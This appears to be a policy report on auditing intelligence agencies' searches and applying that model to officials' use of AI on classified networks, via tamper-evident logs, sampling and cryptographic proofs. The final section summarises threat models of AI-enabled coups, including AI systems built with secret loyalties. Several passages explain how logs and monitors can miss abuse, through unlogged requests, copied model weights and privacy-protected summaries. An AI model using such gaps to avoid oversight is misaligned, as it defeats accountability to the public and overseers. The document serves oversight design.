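Suppose the intelligence analyst works for the FBI and wants to search the Section 702 collection for the citizen's email address. She must select that collection, because the FBI's system has left it out by default since 2021. She then writes down the specific facts that make her expect to find foreign intelligence, and a supervisor or a lawyer must approve the search before she runs it. The system records the search term and marks it as concerning an American.

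Afterwards an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer each check the record to see whether the person who ran the search was looking for foreign intelligence, had a factual basis for expecting to find it, and designed the search to avoid pulling in unrelated material. If she was looking for her former husband, she would have to lie in writing and three people would have to accept the lie.

The Justice Department used to audit only a sample of FBI searches, which its lawyers reviewed on visits to 20 to 30 field offices. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 requires the department to audit every FBI search about an American within 180 days. The NSA's own lawyers approve terms about Americans before analysts use them to search the content of messages, and the Justice Department reviews those approvals later.

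The Justice Department reports each violation it finds to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and to Congress. The FBI also immediately suspends the employee's access to the raw data, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The chief justice selects the court's 11 federal judges. The court can order the government to fix a problem, and it can limit or end the use of Section 702.

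### The FBI's numbers

The government publishes yearly counts of the FBI's searches about Americans. The figures below come from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The second is a staff report, which the board could not vote on because it still lacked a quorum.

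| Period | FBI searches about Americans | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 3,171,012 | One user's bulk searches for possible victims of a Russian cyber threat account for almost all of it |
| Second half of 2021 | 223,041 | The FBI had begun leaving Section 702 data out by default |
| December 2021 to November 2022 | 119,383 | From here on, the FBI counts each search term once, however often staff use it |
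| December 2022 to November 2023 | 57,094 | The FBI began requiring written reasons before a search in September 2023 |
| December 2023 to November 2024 | 5,518 | The 2024 law took effect in April |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | 7,413 | – |

The first figure exaggerates the fall, but the later figures, which are a better guide, still show a drop of 94% between 2022 and 2025. They count search terms, not people, so one person may be counted several times, for a name, a passport number and several email addresses. An "American" can also be a company. If the FBI runs 50 terms together and one belongs to an American, it counts all 50.

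Fewer searches may also mean that staff are avoiding useful ones. Justice Department officials told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff that long forms, constant audits and fear of discipline could be discouraging people from searching. The officials had also heard anecdotally that some FBI employees were reading through the data by hand instead of searching it. That would be slower and would leave fewer searches to audit.

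### The violations

*FBI Section 702 query violations*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, with the problems peaking in late 2020 and early 2021, just before the reforms. An April 2022 court opinion described one search that covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers concluded that only eight of the search terms had strong enough links to foreign influence to justify the search. The public learned of this in May 2023, when the government released the opinion.

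Violation rates have since been low. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (March 2025) summarises audits in 17 FBI field divisions, where 171 of 19,364 searches (0.9%) failed the test. The rates in the court's three previous summaries were 1.8%, 4.2% and 1.1%. Under the new duty to audit every search about an American, the Justice Department had reported 4,732 such searches to the court, of which 31 failed.

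An average error rate can hide an office or employee with a much higher one. In one of the 17 divisions, 46 of 396 searches failed, nearly 12%. Between December 2023 and May 2024 the FBI's overall error rate was 5.29%, largely because one analyst had misunderstood the rules. Without that analyst's searches it would have been 1.61%, so a sample that missed the analyst's office would have put the FBI's error rate at about a third of its actual level.

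The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff put full compliance at 98.66% for the year after the 2024 law, and compliance with the three-part test alone at 99.3%. The second rate is higher because a search can pass the test and still break a rule on approval or paperwork.

The full audit covers only searches that the FBI has identified as being about Americans, so all these rates depend on the person searching to record correctly whether the term belongs to an American. The government's December 2024 quarterly report listed 2,275 such searches and 56 that staff had wrongly recorded as not involving an American. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court concluded that the FBI still needed to improve these records.

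### What the court reads

The surveillance court reviews documents the government submits, not the search logs themselves. Each year the government submits the categories of intelligence it wants to collect, the agencies' rules for collecting, searching and sharing the data, and sworn statements from agency heads. The court also receives quarterly compliance reports and notices of individual violations. It can hold hearings, and it appoints outside lawyers, called amici, who can argue against the government's position. In the March 2025 opinion, the judge took the error rates from Justice Department notices and reports.

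The court therefore depends on the Justice Department to find violations and describe them accurately. The department's auditors are separate from the FBI agents whose searches they check, but both answer to the attorney general. The auditors have still reported embarrassing failures, including those that led to the court's April 2022 opinion.

Judges can also question what the auditors tell them. An NSA system searched Section 702 data for identifiers the agency was already tracking under a presidential order, which defines foreign intelligence more broadly than the surveillance law does. The government investigated and concluded that the searches complied because internal policies narrowed what NSA tracked. The judge did not think the evidence fully supported this conclusion and ordered the government to explain further. In February 2025 the court refused to approve a new programme to collect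 intelligence on the drug trade until the government tightened its rules on Americans' data. It approved an amended version in April.

Some problems take years to reach the court. A software update in November 2020 stopped an FBI system from deleting certain old emails and chats. The FBI kept about 72 million items too long, only some of them from Section 702, and its staff opened 130,514 items after they should have been deleted. The court was still receiving details in December 2024. An auditor who checked only the reasons for searches would have missed this error, because the fault was in the storage.

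The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court also asks about the insider-threat software that can capture prompts on classified networks, because it may copy intercepted messages too. The FBI told the court that its monitoring records probably contained some raw surveillance data, although it had not found any. The court found that the FBI had not met its training requirements for people with access to those records, and ordered it to report on how it was fixing the problem. This part of the precedent applies almost directly to AI, though the government blacked out most of the court's discussion.

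Publication of opinions is partial and slow. The 2024 law gives the government 180 days to review significant opinions for release. The government released the March 2025 opinion on 12 September, almost six months after the judge signed it.

Ordinary courts occasionally review these searches too. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident who pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. The government told him about the Section 702 surveillance only after his plea. In 2019 an appeals court sent the case back because it knew too little about the searches to judge them. A district judge later ruled that some of the searches had violated the Fourth Amendment because the government had no warrant, but she did not suppress the evidence.

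### The filter that nobody was auditing

A 2024 failure at the FBI is the best warning for anyone who wants to apply this system to AI. One of the bureau's databases had an "advanced filter" that let an employee open a foreign target's communications, see a list of everyone who had been in touch with that target, and pick a name to read that person's messages.

In February 2025 the Justice Department decided that each selection was a new search, with the chosen person's account as the search term, although an employee might see it as sorting results already on the screen. Every rule on searches about Americans should therefore have applied. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, the FBI had not counted or tracked these searches. The FBI switched the filter off, but Justice Department auditors told the court that they had no historical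 data to check whether past uses were proper.

Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board judged the privacy risk minimal, because the filter usually showed messages that the first search would have returned anyway. But the official counts for this period presumably omit these searches, and no one can now audit them.

The problem persists. The American Prospect (2026) reported in May that the court had ordered agencies to re-engineer their filter tools to comply with the rules on searches about Americans. The government had not declassified the opinion, so the report relied on talking points the administration had sent to Congress.

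### The law's lapse in 2026

The 2024 law extended Section 702 for only two years. In April 2026 Republicans in Congress were divided over whether to renew it without changes, and President Trump signed an extension to 30 April, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported that Congress then added six more weeks. The authority expired on 12 June. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires Because Donald Trump Tried To Tie It* (2026) attributed the lapse to Trump's attempt to link the renewal to a voting bill, and noted that it might be temporary.

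The expiry did not stop the collection. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explained that the court authorises the programme a year at a time, and the government may continue until the current authorisation runs out. Companies must still hand over data until then, though some lawmakers feared that companies would resist in court. The lapse exposes a weakness in the precedent, because the court's supervision comes from a statute that Congress has to keep renewing, so a deadlock over the surveillance power also puts oversight of it in doubt.

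### Britain, Canada and Norway

In Britain, analysts who examine data that an intelligence agency has collected in bulk have to explain why this is necessary and proportionate, and inspectors check a selection of the explanations. The inspectors work for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the agencies to give the commissioner any information he needs for his work, and access to their systems if he asks for it. One of the commissioner's judges must also approve most of the agencies' intrusive warrants before they take effect.

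The British rules cover more kinds of data than the American audits do, including "bulk personal datasets". These are large collections of information on people who are mostly of no interest to the agency, and the rules cover them even when the agency bought them. If the intelligence analyst built her profile of the citizen from data brokers' records, the Section 702 audits would not apply, because the data did not come from Section 702 collection. The commissioner's inspectors could review a similar search at a British intelligence agency.

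The commissioner must not endanger intelligence operations, and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from his annual report before publication. He also depends on agencies to be candid. MI5, the domestic security agency, broke the rules on storing and deleting intercepted material for years, and some of its staff knew of serious problems well before it told the commissioner in 2019. His inspectors had the right to inspect every system, but they didn't know which one to inspect. Meanwhile, his judges approved MI5's warrants on the understanding that the agency was following the rules.

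Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), created in 2019, has a wider remit. It can review any national security or intelligence activity in any federal department, whichever law the department relied on. It is entitled to almost any information it considers relevant, including confidential legal advice, but not to cabinet secrets. It could review a prompt typed on a classified network even if the prompt involved no surveillance data.

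NSIRA can only recommend changes, which ministers may reject, and it publishes edited versions of its reviews. Although it has a legal right to information, it has not always received it quickly, and in its early years it complained of difficulty getting information from Canada's signals intelligence agency. In January 2026 NSIRA began a review of how the country's security agencies use and govern AI. This is the clearest example of an outside body examining this subject directly, though a review of governance need not involve reading anyone's prompts.

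Norway's EOS Committee goes furthest in inspecting records independently. Parliament elects its members, and its staff run their own searches in the intelligence services' computer systems, so they do not rely on an agency to choose which files to show them. In 2019 the committee reported that the Norwegian police security service had unlawfully gathered information on citizens' air travel.

The EOS Committee reviews conduct after the fact and cannot give the services orders. It generally has no access to certain highly sensitive material at the foreign intelligence service, such as the identities of human sources. It has a stronger power over one programme, the bulk collection of internet traffic that crosses Norway's borders. If it believes the service is breaking the law, it can ask a court in Oslo to stop the collection and order the data deleted.

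None of the three has publicly reported an audit of officials' conversations with a frontier model on a classified network. But their experience counters a common objection to outside review, that only the executive can be trusted inside such systems. Norway, for example, has let a parliamentary committee's staff search its intelligence services' databases for years.

### The European Union's logging rule

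The EU's 2024 AI Act comes close to requiring the records that such bodies would need. Under Article 12, "high-risk" AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems include some that police use to profile people in criminal investigations. These duties have not yet taken effect.

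The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. An intelligence agency that uses such a system to profile a suspect therefore has no duty under the act to keep a log, although a police force using a similar tool on the same person may have one. EU governments have long insisted that national security is their own responsibility, so any logging rule for intelligence agencies would have to come from national law.

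Even where the act applies, the log does not have to contain the full conversation. Article 12 mainly covers events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. It requires a log much closer to the record of a Section 702 search for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. That log must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

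### From queries to conversations

A database search consists of a term, a collection to search and a result, so an auditor can check whether the reason on file justifies the term. Conversations with a model don't divide into self-contained queries like this, because a prompt can depend on earlier ones. An analyst might start with a harmless question about a foreign company, ask who its American contacts are, and then say, "Tell me more about the third one." The last prompt contains no name, so an auditor would need the whole exchange to see that she had begun to investigate a citizen.

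An AI model raises the same problem as the FBI's filter, but is much more flexible. The filter had only a few functions, yet the Justice Department took months to decide whether picking a name from a list counted as a search. With a model, every follow-up question could raise that issue. A rule for AI would have to require either audits of whole sessions or a new justification whenever the user asks about another American.

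Existing rules may already cover part of this. The agencies define a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve raw Section 702 data, which doesn't exclude terms chosen by a model. A search that an AI application ran for an analyst should therefore need the usual reason and approval. But the three-part test depends on the purpose and knowledge of "the person conducting the query", and the application might turn one request into 50 searches using terms the analyst never saw. The nearest equivalent is the FBI's tool for running many searches at once, which staff may use only with a lawyer's approval. Requiring that approval for every such AI request would remove much of the reason for using AI.

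The search rules cover little of what happens after the analyst retrieves the data. An auditor cannot learn from them whether the analyst then asked a model to guess the citizen's politics from his messages, though other rules limit how agencies may keep and share what they find.

The volume of prompts is another obstacle. Three people can review 7,413 search terms one by one in a year, but GenAI.mil alone received tens of millions of prompts in five months. At one minute per prompt, a single full-time reader would need about 185 years to read 20 million. Reviewers would have to rely on samples or on classifiers that flag suspicious sessions.

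Random samples can show how common a mistake is, but they are likely to miss a rare abuse. If auditors read 1% of sessions, an analyst who looks up her former husband once has a 99% chance of escaping notice. If she does it in 100 sessions, the auditors have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. The Justice Department's full audit avoids this problem by concentrating on searches about Americans, and an AI system could try to do the same by flagging every session that names an American. It would miss some of these sessions and flag others wrongly, as FBI staff do when they label their own searches.

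The rule requiring written reasons would be the easiest part to copy. An application could require the analyst to enter a case number and a one-sentence explanation before it answered a question about a named American, and store both with the conversation. The FBI's experience suggests that such a rule changes behaviour, but so many rules changed between 2021 and 2024 that nobody can say how much of the fall in searches was due to this one.

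The court's authority would be the hardest to copy. Judges can demand answers about Section 702 because the government needs their approval every year to continue collecting. An agency that wants to run a model on a Secret network needs approval only from executive branch officials. Unless Congress made the use of such models depend on a court's consent, a judge who disliked the auditors' findings would have no approval to withhold.

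## Could outsiders check the records without seeing the secrets?

To check a classified log, an outsider normally needs a clearance and the agency's cooperation. Cryptography can reduce the need for both. Well-tested methods that take little computing power can show that nobody has altered a log since a certain date, and newer methods can show that an agency followed a rule in a particular case without revealing the details. But all of these methods start from the log the agency kept, so they can't by themselves show that it was complete or accurate to begin with.

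### Hash chains

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the file is a sentence or a library. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the system computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Suppose the intelligence analyst's request for a profile of the citizen is entry 500 in a log of 10,000, and a colleague later changes the name in it. That changes fingerprint 500 and every fingerprint after it. Anyone who wrote down the last fingerprint before the change can recompute the chain and see that the new last fingerprint doesn't match.

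A colleague who controls the server could recompute every fingerprint from 500 onwards, and the new chain would look valid. The last fingerprint therefore has to be kept somewhere he can't reach. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident logs for AI agents, points out a similar weakness in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. CloudTrail can detect changes to its files, but this only works if AWS is trustworthy, so it doesn't help when AWS is a party to the dispute. On a classified network, the agency under review usually controls the log.

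*NovaFabric* (2026) traces this decades-old idea to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes to prove when a document existed. Schneier and Kelsey later designed logs in which an intruder who takes over a machine cannot secretly rewrite the entries made before the break-in. Such logs protect an honest agency from a hacker but do little if the people running the machine are dishonest from the start.

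### Merkle trees

Checking one entry against the end of a hash chain requires material from every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four entries, whose fingerprints are A, B, C and D, it looks like this:

```
            root = hash(AB + CD)
             /              \
     AB = hash(A + B)   CD = hash(C + D)
       /      \           /      \
      A        B         C        D
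```

The fingerprint at the top, called the root, would change if anything in the log changed. Suppose an outside body holds the root and the agency wants to prove that the third entry is in the log. The agency supplies the entry along with the fingerprints D and AB. The outsider computes the entry's fingerprint, C, combines it with D to get CD, and then combines AB with CD. If the result equals the root, the outsider knows that the entry was in the log when the agency deposited the root, without having read any other entry.

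Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2 multiplied by itself 20 times) has 20 levels, so the proof needs 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a related design by Crosby and Wallach that needs 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events, roughly the scale of GenAI.mil. A similar proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps browsers detect fraudulent website certificates, already uses Merkle trees for billions of certificates.

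A root would be easy to take off a classified network. It fits on one line of a printed form, and its length does not reveal how many requests the agency ran that day. An agency could deposit one every midnight with the surveillance court or a congressional committee, though a security officer would still have to approve the transfer. Anyone could alter the day's entries before midnight, so more frequent deposits would protect them better.

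Individual fingerprints need more care than the root. Someone who knows the format of an entry could hash it with one name after another until a fingerprint matched, and learn whom the analyst had looked up. The standard remedy is to add a long random string to each entry before hashing it, which produces what cryptographers call a commitment. The commitment reveals nothing useful until its creator discloses the entry and the random string, and the creator cannot then substitute a different entry.

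Merkle trees are also compatible with lawful deletion. If an agency deletes the text of prompts after 30 days, as GSA does on USAi, it can keep their fingerprints. A later reviewer would see that an entry had existed and that the agency could no longer produce it.

Several recent designs apply these methods to AI. *NovaFabric* seals the record of an AI agent's whole session, adds a trusted timestamp, and keeps a separate Merkle log for each customer. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) makes every piece of evidence the same size, which would also stop an outsider from guessing an entry's contents from its length. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) focuses on ensuring that a record of an AI policy decision survives once the system has acknowledged it. Its system lacks a public witness service, the part that matters most when the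 operator is under suspicion. An agency could adopt the rest on its own, but it would need an outside body to agree to receive the Merkle roots.

### How many entries must a reviewer read?

An unchanged log can still be full of improper requests, so somebody with a clearance has to read some of it. A random sample can be surprisingly small. If a share *p* of the entries is improper, the chance that one random entry is proper is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random entries are all proper is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one improper entry is therefore:

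1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 request in 1,000 is improper, a random sample of 3,000 log entries has about a 95% chance of including at least one improper request. The total number of entries hardly matters when the log is large, so a sample of 3,000 works about as well for 100 million requests as for one million.

| Share of requests that are improper | Chance that 3,000 random entries include one | Entries needed for a 95% chance |
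|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | About 300,000 |

At ten minutes each, which allows some time with the case file, 3,000 entries would take one reviewer 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. An inspector general or a committee could spare that much staff time. But even if the reviewer found nothing wrong in 3,000 entries from a log of 20 million, the log could still contain nearly 20,000 improper requests.

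The formula holds only if the log is complete, the entries are chosen at random, and the reviewer recognises a breach when she sees one. The last condition is doubtful in the analyst's case, because the wording of her request may not reveal her motive. If the reviewer recognises only half of the breaches, her chance of finding one falls from 95% to 78%, and she must check about 6,000 entries to bring it back to 95%.

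A Merkle tree can protect a random sample from tampering. The agency first deposits the root and states how many entries the log contains. The reviewer then draws entry numbers by lot, and the agency must produce those entries with their 640-byte proofs. It cannot replace an embarrassing entry, because the substitute would not match the root. If it says an entry has disappeared, the reviewer can count that as a failure. The agency must deposit the root before the draw, because otherwise it could alter the chosen entries first. Drawing by lot would also improve on the Justice Department's sampling of the FBI's searches, in which the department, the FBI's parent, chose which offices to visit.

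Reviewers could also focus on the requests more likely to involve abuse. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 improper ones, and a classifier gives high risk scores to 10,000 requests, including 500 of the improper ones. One in 20 high-scoring requests is then improper, and a random sample of 59 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one improper request. Claude Gov records scores that a reviewer could use for this purpose if the government allowed access to them. A reviewer should still sample low-scoring requests, because a classifier may not flag a request like the analyst's.

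### Split keys and secure hardware

Sampling exposes some secrets to the reviewer, and an agency may worry that she will read more than her share. Encrypting the log and dividing the key among several bodies, such as a court and a committee, would address this. If the key were the single digit 7, a computer could give the court a random digit, such as 4, and give the committee 3. They would add their digits to recover the key, dropping the tens if the total passed 9. The court's 4 alone is compatible with any key, because the committee could hold any digit. Real keys are far longer but can be divided in the same way. Other versions let any two of three holders rebuild the key, so that one holder cannot block a review by refusing to take part.

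The agency's own security officers need to read logs every day, so splitting the only key would be impractical. The system could instead write a second, encrypted copy for outside review. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) describes an earlier proposal of this kind for wiretaps, in which courts and other auditors could open encrypted duplicates of everything the police collected. The second copy would still have to be stored where the agency could not erase it. If each day's log had its own key, a reviewer who opened one day's log could not read the rest.

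Secure hardware protects the program that writes the log. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the server's administrator cannot alter, and can sign a statement of which program is running there. An outsider could then check that the approved logging program was running. *Right to History* cites one design that keeps an append-only record in trusted hardware and reduces performance by only about 4%.

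The outsider then has to trust the chip. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that this approach is fast but depends on the hardware vendor and the quality of the sealed software. The problem is greater for a government deployment, because the agency controls the building and can work on the machine unsupervised for as long as it likes. Secure hardware would be a good defence against a junior administrator who wants to hide something, but a weaker one against an intelligence service with its own laboratories.

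### A 2018 design for secret court orders

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Frankle and colleagues applied such proofs to the court orders that let US police obtain people's data from technology companies. Courts often seal these orders, and companies may have to keep them secret, so the target rarely learns enough to object.

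One of their examples resembles the case of the analyst's former husband. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to continue a wiretap on a love interest.

In their system, judges, police and companies add entries to a public ledger, and nobody can delete them. When a judge approves an order, she posts the date its seal expires and a commitment to the order. The police post a commitment to their request to the company, together with a proof that the request matches the judge's order, for example that both concern the same email address. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplied and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered. The public can check the proofs without learning the address. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court for the order and confirm that it matches the judge's commitment.

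Linking a request to a particular order might reveal too much, since a criminal gang in a quiet district could guess whom a local judge's order targeted. The police can instead prove that their request matches one of 1,000 recent orders without identifying which one.

The design also produces statistics without collecting the judges' figures in one place. Each judge splits her number into 12 shares, much like the digit above, and sends one to each of 12 federal appeals courts. The courts then compute the national total together. Each judge's figure stays secret as long as at least one of the 12 courts remains honest and keeps its computer secure.

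Frankle and colleagues built the main parts and measured the costs on a computer with 16 processor cores, using simulated data for the statistics.

| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Size of one proof | 287 bytes |
| Making a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that a request matches a particular order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking that it matches one of 100 orders | 40 milliseconds |
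| Checking that it matches one of 1,000 orders | 338 milliseconds |
| Storing the data needed to make each type of proof | About 1 gigabyte |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges through the appeals courts | Under 20 seconds |
| Adding up figures from 300 judges without that arrangement | Nearly 8 minutes |

Some calculations took much longer, such as counting the judges who had issued more than ten orders for Google's data. They ran for tens of minutes, which is still acceptable for a report that comes out twice a year. Computing time was therefore already a poor reason to reject the idea in 2018. MIT CSAIL (2018), where several of the researchers worked, quoted the federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith, whose writing on sealed orders had inspired the project. He called it a "proof of concept" and hoped that court administrators would adopt it.

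Frankle and colleagues suggested extending the system to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which had said it lacked an independent way to assess compliance with its orders. Goldwasser and Park had earlier proposed a cryptographic approach to the secret law that such courts produce, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*.

The method could work for AI prompts if the rule were simple enough. Suppose the analyst's application requires a case number before it answers a question about an American. The agency could prove that her number matches one of 1,000 open investigations without revealing which. It couldn't produce a valid proof for an invented number, but it could for the number of a real but unrelated case, because the proof covers only the number and not her reason for asking. A human reviewer would have to compare her request with the case file to catch that kind of misuse.

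### Proving what the model did

These proofs can also show that a particular model produced a particular answer. In a typical scheme, the operator commits to the model's weights, then proves that running those weights on the logged prompt gives the logged output. If the log contained the right conversation, this could settle whether the model or the human author invented a claim in an intelligence report. It could also reassure a developer that an agency was running the version the developer had supplied.

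The proofs used to be very slow. *DiFR* (2025) called their overhead prohibitive and cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation. The estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, each taking over 13 minutes.

Newer systems prove a whole answer at once. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens per second on one high-end graphics processor, using Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters. At that speed, a 2,000-token answer would take about 38 seconds. Speed is therefore becoming a much weaker objection, although frontier models are probably much larger than 31 billion parameters, and the two systems use different security settings, so the figures are not a controlled comparison.

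A faster approach checks only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes that the operator commit to the model's internal values in a Merkle tree, then reveal the values along selected paths through the model. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full zero-knowledge proof. But the proof is larger, at least 1.7 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and it relies on assumptions about how models behave as well as on cryptography. The commitment is fast enough that an agency could make one for every request and open a few at random.

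*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that hides the model's weights from auditors but does not hide the prompt from the operator. A person using a commercial service might dislike that, but it matters less on a classified network, where the agency that would make the proof already has the prompt.

### The weaknesses found in 2026

Anyone building such a system now has to choose its cryptography carefully. On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods.

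*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from the NSA's list of algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used in cryptography, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Log systems often use elliptic curves to sign entries and roots. Very short zero-knowledge proofs, such as the 287-byte ones from 2018, generally depend on them too.

If the mathematics behind such a proof fails, a dishonest agency could forge evidence that it had followed the rules, but the data behind old proofs might stay secret. Frankle and colleagues chose a type of proof that hides the underlying data even from someone with unlimited computing power. They hoped this guarantee would persuade risk-averse institutions, such as the courts, to consider the system.

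Hash chains and Merkle trees do not need elliptic curves. In *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers*, Valsorda (2026) wrote in October that the family of hash functions that includes SHA-256 "is still fine", and he raised no concern about hashing in his later analysis of the NSA's advice. According to Xia and colleagues, some zero-knowledge systems use hashes instead of elliptic curves and would plausibly survive quantum computers. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards, which include replacements for the vulnerable signatures. The recent discoveries therefore seem to affect the simplest and cheapest of these tools least.

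### Requests that nobody logged

None of these methods proves that the log contains every request. If the analyst's application never wrote her prompt to the log, the chain would still be intact, the root would still match, and a random sample could not include the prompt. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make a log correspond to real events.

Frankle and colleagues' court system solves part of the problem because the organisations involved can report one another. If the police post one request on the ledger and send the company a different one, the company will notice and can tell the judge. But if the police and the company collude and post nothing, the public cannot detect it. The system then relies on judges, who can check the ledger when the data appears as evidence in a trial.

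On a classified network, fewer parties can notice a missing entry. The developer may see nothing, and a profile of a citizen may never come before a court. The integrator and the cloud operator could still help reveal missing entries if each kept its own count of requests. If the integrator's application recorded 900,000 requests in a month and the operator's servers processed a million, a reviewer should ask about the other 100,000. Matching totals would be reassuring, but less so if both companies took instructions from the same official.

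A second copy of the model is harder to detect. The weights are a file, so someone with enough access could copy them to another server and run them without logging. The official server's log would still be accurate, but it would not include the copy's use. A developer could make this more difficult by encrypting the weights so that only a secure chip running the approved logging program could unlock them. The Pentagon would probably resist, given how strongly it objected to the idea that Anthropic might control a model during an operation. Encryption also would not stop an analyst from using a different model, such as one that anybody can download.

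### What summaries of usage could add

Outsiders could use a summary to learn what officials use a model for, without seeing any conversation. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) uses AI to produce such summaries of conversations with Claude. It removes personal details, groups similar conversations, and leaves out groups that are too small. An agency could run a similar tool inside a Secret network and, after a security review, release only the summary.

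Summaries of the records would help people who do not know what to ask. If a summary showed that the share of conversations profiling named people had risen from 1% to 3% in a year, a committee could ask why and request those records. A developer could compare the summary with the limits in its contract. Several agencies could also combine their counts using the method Frankle and colleagues designed for judges, so that Congress would get a total without learning any one agency's figure. Publishing summaries too often would be risky, since a sudden jump in one week could reveal an operation.

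The agency would control the tool and could choose vague categories such as "research support". A cleared reviewer could check the summary against a random sample of conversations. If profiles made up 3% of conversations in the summary, she would expect about 90 in a sample of 3,000, so finding 200 would show that something was wrong.

Removing names from summaries of conversations does not guarantee privacy, because an unusual detail can identify a person. *CanaryBench* (2026) tests such summaries for these leaks. *Urania* (2025) offers a stronger protection called differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that the published result would be almost as likely if any one conversation were left out.

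That protection also hides a single abuse. In the basic version of differential privacy, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor, which is about 2.7 with a common setting. If a summary had a 90% chance of raising an alarm when the log contained the analyst's improper request, it would have at least a 33% chance of raising the same alarm when the log did not contain it. *Clio*'s minimum group size has a similar effect, because one request for a profile of a journalist would not form a large enough group to appear.

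Repeated abuse is more likely to show up in the summaries. *Urania*'s privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately, not everything one person types. That weakens privacy for ordinary users but could help oversight. If the analyst looked up her former husband once, the summary would hide it, but if her office compiled 300 profiles of journalists, they might appear as a separate topic.

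## Does outside reading of the records guard against abuse of power?

Outside reading of the records would probably catch some abuses of a classified AI system, especially those that one person commits or that an office repeats for months. It would do less against a sudden seizure of power or abuse that looks lawful. Its advocates expect it to matter more as AI takes over officials' work, because that leaves fewer people who might refuse an unlawful order or report it.

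### Fewer people to refuse

In September 1972 President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters locked the list in his safe and did nothing. Nixon could not go through the tax returns himself, so the plan depended on officials like Walters.

As O'Keefe argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), this dependence is one of the main checks on a president. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values and duty to the Constitution, and they lack many of the president's legal protections. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea, where several commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis.

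AI could make such people unnecessary. O'Keefe imagines a system that combines purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications to identify possible crimes. The system would also obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. It would find thousands of real offences. A malicious government could use it only against its opponents, and defendants rarely succeed in arguing that prosecutors singled them out.

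Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar took this reasoning furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), arguing that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, or the head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems. A few officials could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves. The paper recommends that AI projects enforce rules against misuse and share frontier systems with several stakeholders, and that governments increase their oversight of these projects.

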